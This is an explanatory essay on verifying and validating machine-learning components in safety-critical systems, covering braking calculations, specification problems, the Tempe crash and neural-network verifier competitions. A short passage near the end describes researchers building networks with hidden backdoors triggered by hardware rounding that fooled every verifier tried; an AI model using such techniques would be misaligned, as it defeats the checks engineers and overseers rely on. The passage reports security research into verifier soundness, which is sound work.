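# Verification and validation of machine-learning systems, and the role of simulation

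## Verification, validation and learned components

Engineers verify and validate a system before they let people depend on it. Verification means checking that a system or component meets its stated specification, and validation means checking that a system is fit for its intended use in its real surroundings. The software engineer Barry Boehm summarized verification as the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" Both questions appear in UC Irvine's course slides *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010).

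The slides include a sample specification for train doors. One requirement is that the doors open when the train stops, and its success criterion is that they open at a ground speed of 0 mph. A programmer can meet that criterion exactly and a tester can confirm it, so the doors pass verification. But the doors would also open if the train stopped at a red signal in a tunnel. The fault is in the requirement rather than the code, and someone has to think about railways to notice it.

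Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, described a real order-processing system whose programmers worked in exemplary style but had spent too little effort deciding what the system should do. The system was slower, more error-prone and more frustrating than the manual procedure it replaced. Boehm concluded that an engineer who turns an arbitrary specification into a correct program has done only part of the job.

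People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Boehm's formal 1984 definition, quoted in the UC Irvine slides, describes validation as a check at the end of development that the software complies with its requirements, which sounds much like verification. *The difference between verification and validation* (Easterbrook, 2010) reproduces an explanation written for NASA in the 1990s that ties validation to the customer's actual needs. The sense that matters here is validation against those needs rather than against documents.

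Machine learning uses "validation" in another sense, which causes confusion. Developers usually divide their example data into three parts. The algorithm uses the training set to adjust the model. The developers use the validation set to compare versions of the model and choose settings, such as how long to train, and they keep the test set back for a final estimate of accuracy. A good score on the validation set therefore shows that a model performs well on more data from the same source, although it slightly overstates the model's accuracy because the developers picked the version that scored best. The score does not show whether the model is fit for use on a particular road, so a "validated" model in a machine-learning paper may have had no validation in the engineer's sense.

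### From hazard to tested code

In conventional safety engineering, engineers first list the hazards, meaning the situations that could lead to injury or damage, and rate the risk of each by how often the harm might occur and how severe it would be. They then write requirements that reduce the risk to a tolerable level, design and build the system to meet them, and check that it does. The main standard for cars is ISO 26262. Under this standard, engineers combine the probability of exposure to a hazard, the driver's ability to control it and the severity of the outcome into a level from A to D, which determines how rigorous development and verification must be (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019, *Safely Entering the Deep*).

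If a small driverless shuttle travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and brakes at 5 m/s², its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration, 10² / (2 × 5), or 10 m. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 20 m ahead, the shuttle covers the first 10 m in one second, so full braking must begin within one second of the pedestrian's appearance. The system takes 0.5 s to react after the first camera frame in which it detects the pedestrian, including computation and the action of the brakes, so it must detect the pedestrian within 0.5 s. At 10 frames a second, it can fail to detect the pedestrian in the first five frames and still stop in time.

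| Frames missed at the start | Full braking begins after | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 s | 15 m | stops 5 m short |
| 5 | 1.0 s | 10 m | stops just at the pedestrian |
| 6 | 1.1 s | 9 m | hits at about 3 m/s |
| 10 | 1.5 s | 5 m | hits at about 7 m/s |

The calculations assume that the pedestrian stands still, that a frame arrives the moment the pedestrian appears, and that the brakes apply full force as soon as they engage.

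In a conventional project, the engineers would now divide this requirement among the parts of the shuttle. The brake controller, for instance, must command full braking whenever a pedestrian is in the shuttle's path and within a given distance. A programmer writes a function that does this and records which requirement it implements. Engineers use this record, called traceability, to find requirements that no code implements yet and to question code that doesn't correspond to any requirement. They verify the system level by level, which Pezze and Young's textbook chapter describes as checking that each description of the system is consistent with the next, more detailed one, down to the code.

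Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, reports that the independent test team at the American company TRW refused to accept a module until someone had run every statement and branch in it. A branch is one of the ways out of a decision in the code. If the code reads "if a pedestrian is in the path, brake; otherwise, carry on", a tester who tries only empty roads never runs the braking branch. Safety-critical software in airliners must meet a stricter criterion, which Hayhurst and Veerhusen discuss in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. Testers must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own.

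Tests that run every branch of a program are good evidence because programmers usually write a branch for each special case they think of, so the branches roughly map the cases that the program distinguishes. Running them all shows that each of these cases has been tested at least once, but it cannot reveal a case that nobody thought of.

### What training does to the chain

Suppose now that the shuttle uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. The network is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. It is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm changes the weights step by step to reduce the network's errors on a collection of labelled images.

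The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) is the fullest recent account of how this affects safety engineering. It was written by a committee convened to bring machine learning and safety engineering together. It covers physical systems such as vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, but not chatbots. It reflects what was known at the end of 2024, and its findings are expert judgements based on existing work. Its central finding is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, which they will have to reconcile.

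The first thing lost with a learned component is traceability from requirements to code. No single line of code implements "detect a pedestrian at 20 m". The code multiplies, adds and compares, and the same code could detect pedestrians or tumours, depending on the weights. Reading the weights does not help either. The National Academies judge it impossible at present to inspect the inside of a large network for gaps and errors. The component's training examples take the place of a written specification.

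That specification is always incomplete, since nobody can photograph every pedestrian in every light. Safety then rests on an assumption of smoothness, that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. This sounds reasonable for a pedestrian at three in the afternoon when the examples cover noon and dusk. But it is hard to say which examples a child in a rain cape behind a pushchair lies between, or whether the case lies between any.

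Running every line of code also loses nearly all its value as a test of a neural network. A single picture of an empty road runs practically every statement in the detector, and a picture with a pedestrian runs the same statements with different numbers. The cases that the network distinguishes are in the weights, so testers can't use branches in the code to identify them, as they can in ordinary software. Borg and colleagues conclude that source code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing, both of which ISO 26262 prescribed at the time, do not apply to deep networks, and the Swedish automotive experts in their workshops agreed that the standard and the technology largely conflict. Six years later, the National Academies wrote more mildly that the traditional techniques "may not be sufficient". The milder wording is fair in one respect, because ordinary tests still catch ordinary faults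 in the software around a network, such as a routine that feeds it images at the wrong size.

Retraining can also invalidate earlier test results. When an engineer changes one function in a conventional program, the traceability records show which requirements it affects and which tests to run again. Changes to a network can't be isolated in this way, because training may adjust every weight and each weight affects the output for many images. A team that adds pictures of wheelchair users to fix one weakness can alter the network's response to cyclists, so tests run before the retraining can't be assumed to apply afterwards. The team can't avoid this problem by training only once, because new kinds of vehicle and obstacle keep appearing. The National Academies regard continual retraining as a requirement for any system that works in such an open world.

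Formal methods do not scale to large networks, so verification, according to the National Academies, "is forced to rely on testing", which means running the network on data and counting its mistakes. The committee illustrates a weakness of such tests with a system for telling bears from dogs that had come to rely on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. If the test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, the bears in them also stand in snow, and the system scores very well. It then meets its accuracy requirement and passes verification, yet it is useless in a summer forest. The committee therefore wants a separate team to specify and collect the test data, just as conventional practice separates testers from builders. It also concedes that some of the necessary assumptions, above all that the data vary in every way that will matter later, cannot be checked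 before release.

The National Academies also compare a score of 97.0 per cent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which they call a common baseline for safety-critical systems. Taken literally, the network errs some thirty million times too often. The comparison is rough, because the 97.0 per cent comes from a 2019 paper and mislabelling a photograph is not equivalent to causing an accident. Still, no plausible gain in accuracy would close a gap that large. The committee responds in two ways that are somewhat in tension. It calls for learned components with verified accuracy throughout their domain, and it tells engineers to design systems that stay safe even when their components err, for example by adding radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) for the moments when the camera fails. Existing methods cannot verify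 accuracy throughout a component's domain, so an engineer with a vehicle to release has to design for component errors.

### Components and conditions

To design around an unreliable part, engineers need to know where it is in the system. Perception components turn sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as a pedestrian standing still 20 m ahead. Decision components use that description to choose what the vehicle does. In the typical self-driving car that the National Academies describe, perception alone contains eight computer-vision components. Other modules merge their outputs and locate the vehicle on a map, and further modules then plan its path. Developers can train nearly any of these components or write them by hand. In the simplest version of the shuttle, only the pedestrian detector is learned. The rule that applies the brakes is ordinary code, so branch tests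 still apply to it.

Engineers must also state the operational design domain, or ODD, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which a system is meant to operate. The National Academies give the example of a vehicle that drives itself only on freeways, by day and in good weather. For the shuttle, the ODD might be mapped campus roads in dry daylight at no more than 10 m/s. The limits on weather and speed both affect whether the shuttle can stop in time. At 10 m/s on a wet road that reduces braking to 4 m/s², the braking distance grows to 12.5 m and the spare time halves to a quarter of a second. At 12 m/s on a dry road, reaction and braking together take 20.4 m, and the shuttle hits the pedestrian even if the detector never misses a frame.

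A limit of this kind protects people only if the vehicle can detect when it has left its ODD. Satellite positioning shows which road the vehicle is on. Fog is harder to detect because the natural sensor for it is a camera, and the learned component that interprets the camera's images also makes errors.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test uses fixed inputs, while in a closed-loop test the system's actions affect its later inputs. Playing recorded video to the shuttle's detector is an open-loop test, because the detector's output does not change the next frame. Open-loop tests are repeatable and take few resources to run, and they suit perception components, which describe one scene after another.

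Per-frame scores can also mislead. Suppose engineers have ten recordings of the shuttle approaching a pedestrian, each with the 20 frames it takes to cover 20 m at full speed. One detector misses a single frame in each of six recordings, while another misses the first six frames of one recording. Both score 97 per cent. If the brakes stay on once triggered, the shuttle with the first detector loses at most a tenth of a second and stops in time on all ten occasions. With the second, it starts braking six frames late in one recording and hits the pedestrian. Misses tend to cluster like this because a dark coat against a dark hedge looks much the same from one frame to the next.

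The problem is more fundamental for decision components. If a planner steers slightly too far to the left on recorded data, the next frame puts it back where the original driver was. On the road it would continue from its own error, and the errors could add up. Testing for that requires a closed loop, and therefore a place where the shuttle can fail without hurting anyone. This can be a test track with a foam dummy, or a simulator that computes each new camera image from what the shuttle has just done.

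## Stating what a learned component must do

In a closed-loop test, the shuttle either stops short of the foam dummy or hits it, so a failure is obvious. Tests of a single component are harder to judge. A "test oracle" is whatever determines whether a test's outcome is right or wrong. For the brake controller, the oracle is the written requirement, which a few lines of code can check. An equivalent requirement for the pedestrian detector would have to specify the right answer for every image the camera could produce, and nobody knows how to write one.

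### The missing definition

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue that this difficulty conflicts with an assumption in ISO 26262 that engineers can specify a component's safety requirements completely. A vehicle among people has to recognise human categories such as "pedestrian", which rules capture only partly. Without a complete specification, engineers cannot fully verify the component. Salay and Czarnecki weighted the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 by how strongly the standard recommends them, and found that about half become unusable without a specification, even if engineers can read the implementation.

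Every attempt to define "pedestrian" introduces terms that also need defining. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts with the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which requires a definition of "person", and so on. A more formal definition might be "an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected". Salay and Czarnecki point out that a program would then need definitions of "leg" and "torso" in terms of pixels, which are no easier to write. They call this the grounding problem. The formal definition also leaves out wheelchair users and anyone whose head is hidden behind a sign. A rule that identified pedestrians from pixels without error would itself be a perfect detector, so nobody would need to train one.

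I find no gap in this argument as far as the word "pedestrian" goes.

But it assumes that the shuttle needs the concept of a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki themselves observe that engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 meters" precisely and program it with radar and lidar, and a vehicle that detects every obstacle also detects every pedestrian. A shuttle that brakes for anything solid in its path doesn't need a definition of a pedestrian, though it will sometimes stop needlessly. Treating all obstacles alike becomes a more serious problem when the vehicle cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to know which is a person.

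The argument also holds verification to a high standard. An oracle only has to judge the tested cases, and a person can spot the pedestrian in a photograph without a definition. A definition would also cover the photographs nobody has looked at, just as one line about the brake controller covers infinitely many combinations of speed and distance. A thousand labelled photographs cover only a thousand cases. Without such a definition, engineers cannot fully verify a pedestrian detector, whether they train it or write it by hand. They can still check weaker statements, though these vary considerably in value.

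### Requirements that need no definition

Labelled data usually substitute for a specification, but Salay and Czarnecki reject the training set as an adequate one. Training pushes a network towards the right answers on that set, so agreement with it is not an independent check. The most dangerous cases are also often rare in the data because they are rare on the road. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) adds that someone must validate the data as correct and complete, although nobody has a precise notion of "complete" here. Labelling also involves decisions that the labels don't show, such as whether a woman pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian or a cyclist.

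Salay and Czarnecki propose to amend ISO 26262 so that engineers write down requirements for the data and the strongest partial description they can give of the component's behaviour. For the shuttle, the data might have to include pedestrians at every distance up to 20 m in every kind of light that the ODD allows, which a tester can verify by counting. The partial description might include a necessary condition, such as Salay and Czarnecki's example that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 m) tall. This condition rules out some false alarms but doesn't help find pedestrians the component has missed, such as a child.

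Local robustness is a more mathematical property, which requires that small changes to an input not change the answer. If *f* is the detector and *x* an image, then *f*(*x*′) must equal *f*(*x*) for every image *x*′ in which each pixel differs from its counterpart in *x* by at most a small amount ε. The detector's own answer for *x* serves as the oracle, so the property doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian. Because local robustness is so precisely defined, methods that prove properties of networks often target it.

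This is still a weak safety requirement, because a detector that never reports a pedestrian satisfies it. Engineers also have to choose the images around which it should hold. If it applied around every possible image, the detector would have to give the same answer to all of them, because a long enough series of tiny changes can turn any image into any other. The National Academies add that changes that matter in practice, such as a change in the weather, often have no simple description in terms of altered pixels.

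Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, proposed requiring that larger changes to an image not affect a system's decision if they do not affect a person's. They measured visual change on a scale that starts at 0 for changes that are invisible or improve the picture. They used data from about 2,000 people, who had to recognise cars in pictures altered in eight ways, including blur, brightness and artificial frost. For frost, they put the limit of human tolerance at 0.84. A network's accuracy on frosted pictures up to that limit must be no lower than its accuracy on the originals. When they applied such requirements to 13 trained networks, they found weaknesses that existing methods had missed.

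This improves on using imperceptible changes because it ties the size of the change to evidence about people. But it compares the network with its own accuracy on the original pictures, so an inaccurate network can pass if it is equally inaccurate on the changed ones. The method also leaves out changes over time, which matter a great deal for a shuttle that receives ten frames a second.

Metamorphic relations extend the idea from answers that should stay the same to answers that should change in a known way. Salay and Czarnecki write the general form as *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *g*′(*F*(*I*)), where *g* is a change to the input *I* and *g*′ is the matching change to the output. For example, if a tester mirrors a picture, the detector's box around a pedestrian should move to the mirrored position. The oracle compares the two outputs with each other, so neither input needs a label. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*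 (2022), which presents the safety argument for an experimental emergency-braking system, describes two tools that work this way. DeepTest transforms existing images to expose faults in self-driving networks, and DeepRoad uses a second network to generate realistic test images.

A detector that misses the same pedestrian in a picture and its altered copy still passes a test that only checks whether the two answers match. Testers can catch this error by starting from labelled pictures. Each altered copy keeps the original's label, so one human judgement yields many test cases. Testers must still judge which alterations should leave the answer unchanged, since light fog should not affect it but fog thick enough to hide the pedestrian should.

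### A requirement on the whole shuttle

Engineers can avoid referring to pixels by stating the requirement for the whole vehicle. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that safety properties usually concern the system together with its environment. For example, "The shuttle shall not hit a pedestrian" is about positions, which instruments can measure on a test track and a simulator already stores.

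Signal temporal logic is a widely used language for such requirements. It describes quantities that vary over time, with operators such as "always" (written □), "eventually" (◇) and "until". The shuttle must always keep more than 0 m from the pedestrian, or

□<sub>[0,*T*]</sub> (*d* > 0)

where *d* is the distance from the front of the shuttle to the pedestrian and *T* is the length of the run.

A run can also satisfy a formula by a wide or a narrow margin, called its robustness value (unrelated to local robustness). For this formula, the value is the smallest *d* in the run. Suppose *d* goes negative once the shuttle passes the pedestrian's position, and the detector misses the first *k* frames. The shuttle then stops 5 − *k* metres short of the pedestrian, because it travels 1 m further for each missed frame. The robustness value is 5 m with no misses and −1 m with six. With five it is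 0, and the run breaks the formula because the shuttle touches the pedestrian as it stops. Engineers who want a larger margin can write *d* > 1 instead. A pass-or-fail oracle would treat runs with margins of 5 m and 0.1 m alike, but a search program can use the robustness value to identify which is closer to failure.

Larger formulas combine the margins of their parts. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The aircraft are safe if either separation exceeds its limit, so the margin at any moment is the larger of the two surpluses, and the robustness value is the smallest such margin during the flight. At 700 feet horizontally and 50 feet vertically, the surpluses are 200 and −50, so the margin is 200 feet. Corso and colleagues warn that when a formula mixes quantities on different scales,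 the one with the larger numbers can dominate the result.

A shuttle that never leaves its depot satisfies "always keep more than 0 m from the pedestrian", so engineers also need an "eventually" formula, such as "the shuttle comes within 10 m of its next stop in the next 100 seconds". Others have formalised whole sets of driving rules. One example, cited by the Stanford AI Lab, is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model that turns rules such as "don't rear-end anyone" into mathematical statements about what a vehicle may do.

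Whoever places the dummy on the test track or sets up the simulation decides what counts as a pedestrian. *CAMUS* (2019) builds on this by treating the simulator's settings as the specification, so that a pedestrian is whatever the simulator draws when set to include one. Engineers can then formally state and check properties of a perception network. The result holds for simulated pedestrians, and how far it carries over to real ones, such as people in rain capes, depends on the simulator.

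### Why accuracy per frame is a poor requirement

The detector's developers need a target for their own component, because a requirement on the whole shuttle doesn't specify what the detector must do. A percentage of frames is the obvious choice, but it is an unreliable measure of safety. Detectors with equal percentages can differ in safety, as the ten recordings showed, and the one with the better percentage can even be more dangerous.

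Suppose that a detector misses 10 per cent of frames, that each miss is independent of the others, and that missing a pedestrian in the first six frames is enough for an impact. The chance of missing all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. A second detector finds nearly everyone in every frame, but one pedestrian in 1,000 is invisible to it, perhaps because of unusual clothing. It misses that pedestrian in every frame, so the chance of an impact is at least one in 1,000. If each pedestrian appears in the same number of frames, the second detector scores 99.9 per cent per frame and the first scores 90 per cent, but the second leads to a thousand times as many impacts.

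*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* shows how engineers derive component targets. SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" leads to requirements against missed pedestrians, and the "only if" to requirements against unnecessary braking, which can also be fatal. The targets include a miss rate of at most 7 per cent within 50 m. In addition, in 99 per cent of sequences of five consecutive frames, the detector must not miss any pedestrian within 80 m in more than one frame.

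The sequence rule is an improvement, because it takes account of misses that cluster in time. Yet it would choose the wrong detector for the shuttle. With independent misses at 10 per cent, about 8 per cent of five-frame sequences contain two or more misses, so the one-in-a-million detector fails. The detector with the invisible pedestrians passes easily, since about 99.9 per cent of its sequences are perfect. The rule still averages over everyone the vehicle meets. A better target for the shuttle would limit the share of *approaches* in which the detector misses all of the first six frames, and would do so separately for groups such as children and wheelchair users. (SMIRK is a different system, built for a simulator, and its designers did not write the rule with this shuttle in mind.)

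Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, worked out how a lidar detector's missed frames relate to crashes when a vehicle approaches a stopped car. The vehicle's software keeps tracking a car through eight missed frames and loses it at the ninth. Using physics and simulation, they found that braking is dangerously interrupted only if the detector misses the car in at least 14 frames during an approach of up to 55 frames. In ordinary scenes, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2 per cent of 1,479 test frames. They raised this estimate to 6.7 per cent to allow for sampling error. At that rate, if misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more during an approach is at most about 1 in 87,000.

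Salay and colleagues had only 67 frames of crowded scenes. The measured miss rate was slightly lower, at 4.5 per cent, but allowing for the small sample raised it to 11 per cent and the chance of a dangerous pattern to about 1 in 500. More data would probably lower that figure, but it would not fix the assumption that misses are independent, which they concede is wrong for unusual cars, where one miss makes all the later ones likely. In the extreme case where every miss came from cars that the detector never finds, the same 6.7 per cent miss rate would produce the dangerous pattern in about 1 approach in 15, more than 5,000 times as often as it would if misses were independent.

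### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the vehicle's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

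| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the left |
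| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also predicted paths from the typical goal of each class of object, and the design, in the NTSB's words, "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could predict such a crossing from her observed speed, but only if it consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

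The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to hold back braking for one second, because the company was concerned about false alarms, and to leave the response to the human operator. After that second, the car could no longer avoid a crash within the software's braking limit, so the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). The operator had been looking down towards a phone that was streaming video. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

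This was mainly a failure of validation, because the design did not fit the streets where Uber was using it. The software discarded the tracking history, assigned no goal of crossing and held back the brakes, all as its designers intended, so a tester who checked those functions against the design would have passed them. There is some case for calling the misclassification a failure of verification, since classifying a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle is wrong under any labelling scheme, and a test on labelled recordings would have counted it as an error. But a learned classifier will make errors, and the rest of the design turned this one into a collision.

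This was a development vehicle that nobody had yet declared fit for use, and road tests are meant to find such gaps. The Stanford AI Lab lists missing requirements among the faults that testing can discover. But a road test of an unvalidated system needs other protection for the public, and Uber had removed some of it. It had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, partly to avoid radar interference, and cut the crew from two operators to one. When Volvo later simulated its own braking system in 20 variations of the crash, assuming ideal sensors, the car avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

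Uber also had reason to include the missing requirement. Its fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered jaywalkers. Uber changed the software only after the crash, enabling it to predict such a crossing and keep an object's history when its classification changed.

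## Proving properties of neural networks

A test shows what a system does on one input, so even a million tests leave most inputs untried. A proof can cover every input in a stated set. The engineer supplies a network *f*, a set *X* of inputs and a condition on the outputs. A program called a verifier then searches for a proof that *f*(*x*) meets the condition for every *x* in *X*, or for a counterexample, an *x* in *X* for which *f*(*x*) fails the condition. It often runs out of time before finding either. For local robustness, *X* contains every image within ε of a given photograph.

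*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines two qualities a verifier should have. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. An unsound verifier can certify a dangerous network, while an incomplete one leaves some questions open.

### Bounds and branches

Most networks consist of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of values from the layer before and applies a fixed function to it, very often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. ReLU(*z*) equals *z* when *z* is positive, in which case the unit is "active", and 0 otherwise. A network with two inputs and two such units might compute

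*y* = ReLU(*a* + *b*) + ReLU(*a* − *b*), with *a* and *b* between −1 and 1.

Suppose the engineer wants a proof that *y* never exceeds 2.5.

The method that takes the least computation is to pass intervals through the network. Both *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2, and *y* is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method treats the two ReLU outputs as independent. They cannot both be 2 at once, since the first reaches 2 only when *b* = 1 and the second only when *b* = −1.

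Linear relaxation preserves some of it. The verifier replaces each ReLU with a straight line that lies on or above it throughout its interval. For *z* between −2 and 2, the tightest such line is *z*/2 + 1, which meets the ReLU at both ends. Adding the two lines gives

*y* ≤ (*a* + *b*)/2 + 1 + (*a* − *b*)/2 + 1 = *a* + 2 ≤ 3.

The two *b* terms cancel, which is how the method accounts for the conflict between the ReLUs. In a deeper network, the verifier also needs lines below each ReLU, because a negative weight in a later layer turns a lower bound into an upper one. Both methods are forms of bound propagation.

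A bound of 3 still doesn't prove that *y* stays below 2.5, so the verifier splits the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. If the first ReLU is inactive, *y* equals the output of the second, which is at most 2, so this case needs no further splitting. If the first ReLU is active, it equals *a* + *b* exactly, but relaxing the second still gives only *y* ≤ 3, so the verifier splits again. With both active, *y* = (*a* + *b*) + (*a* − *b*) = 2*a*, which is at most 2. With only the first active, *y* = *a* + *b*, which is also at most 2. So *y* is at most 2 in every case, which proves that it stays below 2.5. The bound is exact, since *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 give *y* = 2. The same input would be a counterexample to the claim that *y* stays below 1.5.

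The verifier needed three cases here instead of four because one bound was tight enough to close a branch early. In the worst case, no branch closes early, and a network with *n* ReLUs produces 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known algorithm can take exponential time on some instances. Practical problems are often much easier, because many ReLUs stay active or stay inactive over the whole input set and need no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs settled all the others.

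### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

Their main application was ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid an intruder. The original design looks up its advice in a table of over 2 GB, which is too large for older aircraft computers, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). For an early prototype, researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in less than 3 MB. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. Each network handles one combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

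These five inputs, unlike pixels, have a physical meaning, so "the intruder is straight ahead and approaching" can be written as a range of distances, angles and speeds. The networks are also small, but each has 300 ReLUs, so a verifier that split on every one would still have to check about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> cases.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One is that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. They proved this for all 42 networks they tested it on, in just under eight hours of computing. Checking another property, about a distant and much slower intruder, took four and a half days for 41 networks and timed out on four more. They also found an input on which one network departed from the expected advice and disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the developers planned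 to correct it by retraining.

Another property failed on 35 networks because the property itself was wrong. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and slow. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn they may score "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is distant. The researchers judged this acceptable. As with the train doors that open in a tunnel, someone who understood the application had to decide whether the requirement was right.

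### The verification competition

Verifiers have improved greatly since then. The field has held an annual competition since 2020, in which the organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Seven tools completed the 2025 edition, and its regular track had 16 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, 2025). The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 sets, containing 3,373 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors, won both editions.

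A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for an incorrect result, and gets nothing if it gives up. The organisers then rescale the scores so that the best tool on each set gets 100. NeuralSAT got 963 of 1,080 problems right on one set, but the penalties for 86 incorrect results left it with no points there, and it came fourth overall.

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and no incorrect results. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The 94 per cent depends partly on the choice of problems, because nearly a third of them concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. Without them, its rate is 91 per cent.

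The winner's results on six of the sets show where the difficulty is:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
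| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem within a limit of about two minutes per problem, including those that Reluplex had failed to solve. They also ran on much newer hardware. Of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN failed to solve, 207 involved networks that process or generate images.

The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network, but its problems include changes to a single pixel, which leave most of its ReLUs fixed. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but were much harder, because they contain functions more complicated than ReLUs. The image networks also look worse than they are, because the proposers of the two small-photograph sets and the transformer set removed the problems that a simple method could prove.

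One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but these are difficult to assess. ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere, and the transformer problems are unlikely to expose a verifier that wrongly reports a proof, because the proposers had also removed those for which an automated attack found a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the verifier.

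Some researchers train networks to be easier to verify. The competition included six of these networks, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 problems about them, nearly a third of which it had failed to finish in 1,000 seconds in an earlier trial. The training also reduces accuracy. One of the networks sorts small pictures into ten categories, and its proposers wanted its answers to stay the same when every pixel changed by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. It classified 57 per cent of the original pictures correctly, and a verifier could prove that it would remain correct under such changes on only 35 per cent.

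### Rounding errors

Most verifiers model a network as computing with exact real numbers. A computer rounds after each operation, so its answer depends on its precision and on the order of the operations. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup>, which comes to 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision. Parallel processors may change the order of operations from one run to the next.

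Szász and colleagues used this to build networks with hidden backdoors. Certain sums inside such a network come out differently on a particular kind of hardware, and the difference triggers another behaviour. Every verifier they tried failed to bound the deployed network's outputs correctly. This attack requires someone to tamper with the network. Without tampering, rounding usually shifts the outputs only slightly, so it can invalidate a proof mainly when the property holds by a tiny margin. An engineer could require a larger margin, but would still need a bound on the rounding error to choose its size. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, because its rounding errors have a known limit.

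Rounding also affected the fairness of the competition. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample if it broke the property within a small tolerance. Two tools could then give opposite answers and both be right, if one proved the exact property and the other found a counterexample to the relaxed one. In 2026 the counterexample's input had to lie exactly within the permitted set, and the organisers computed the network's output with one fixed version of the software. If the output broke the property only when a tolerance of 10<sup>−4</sup> was allowed, the tool still got full points, but the organisers didn't penalise a rival that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because their reference software also rounds.

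### Small changes, fog and unusual clothing

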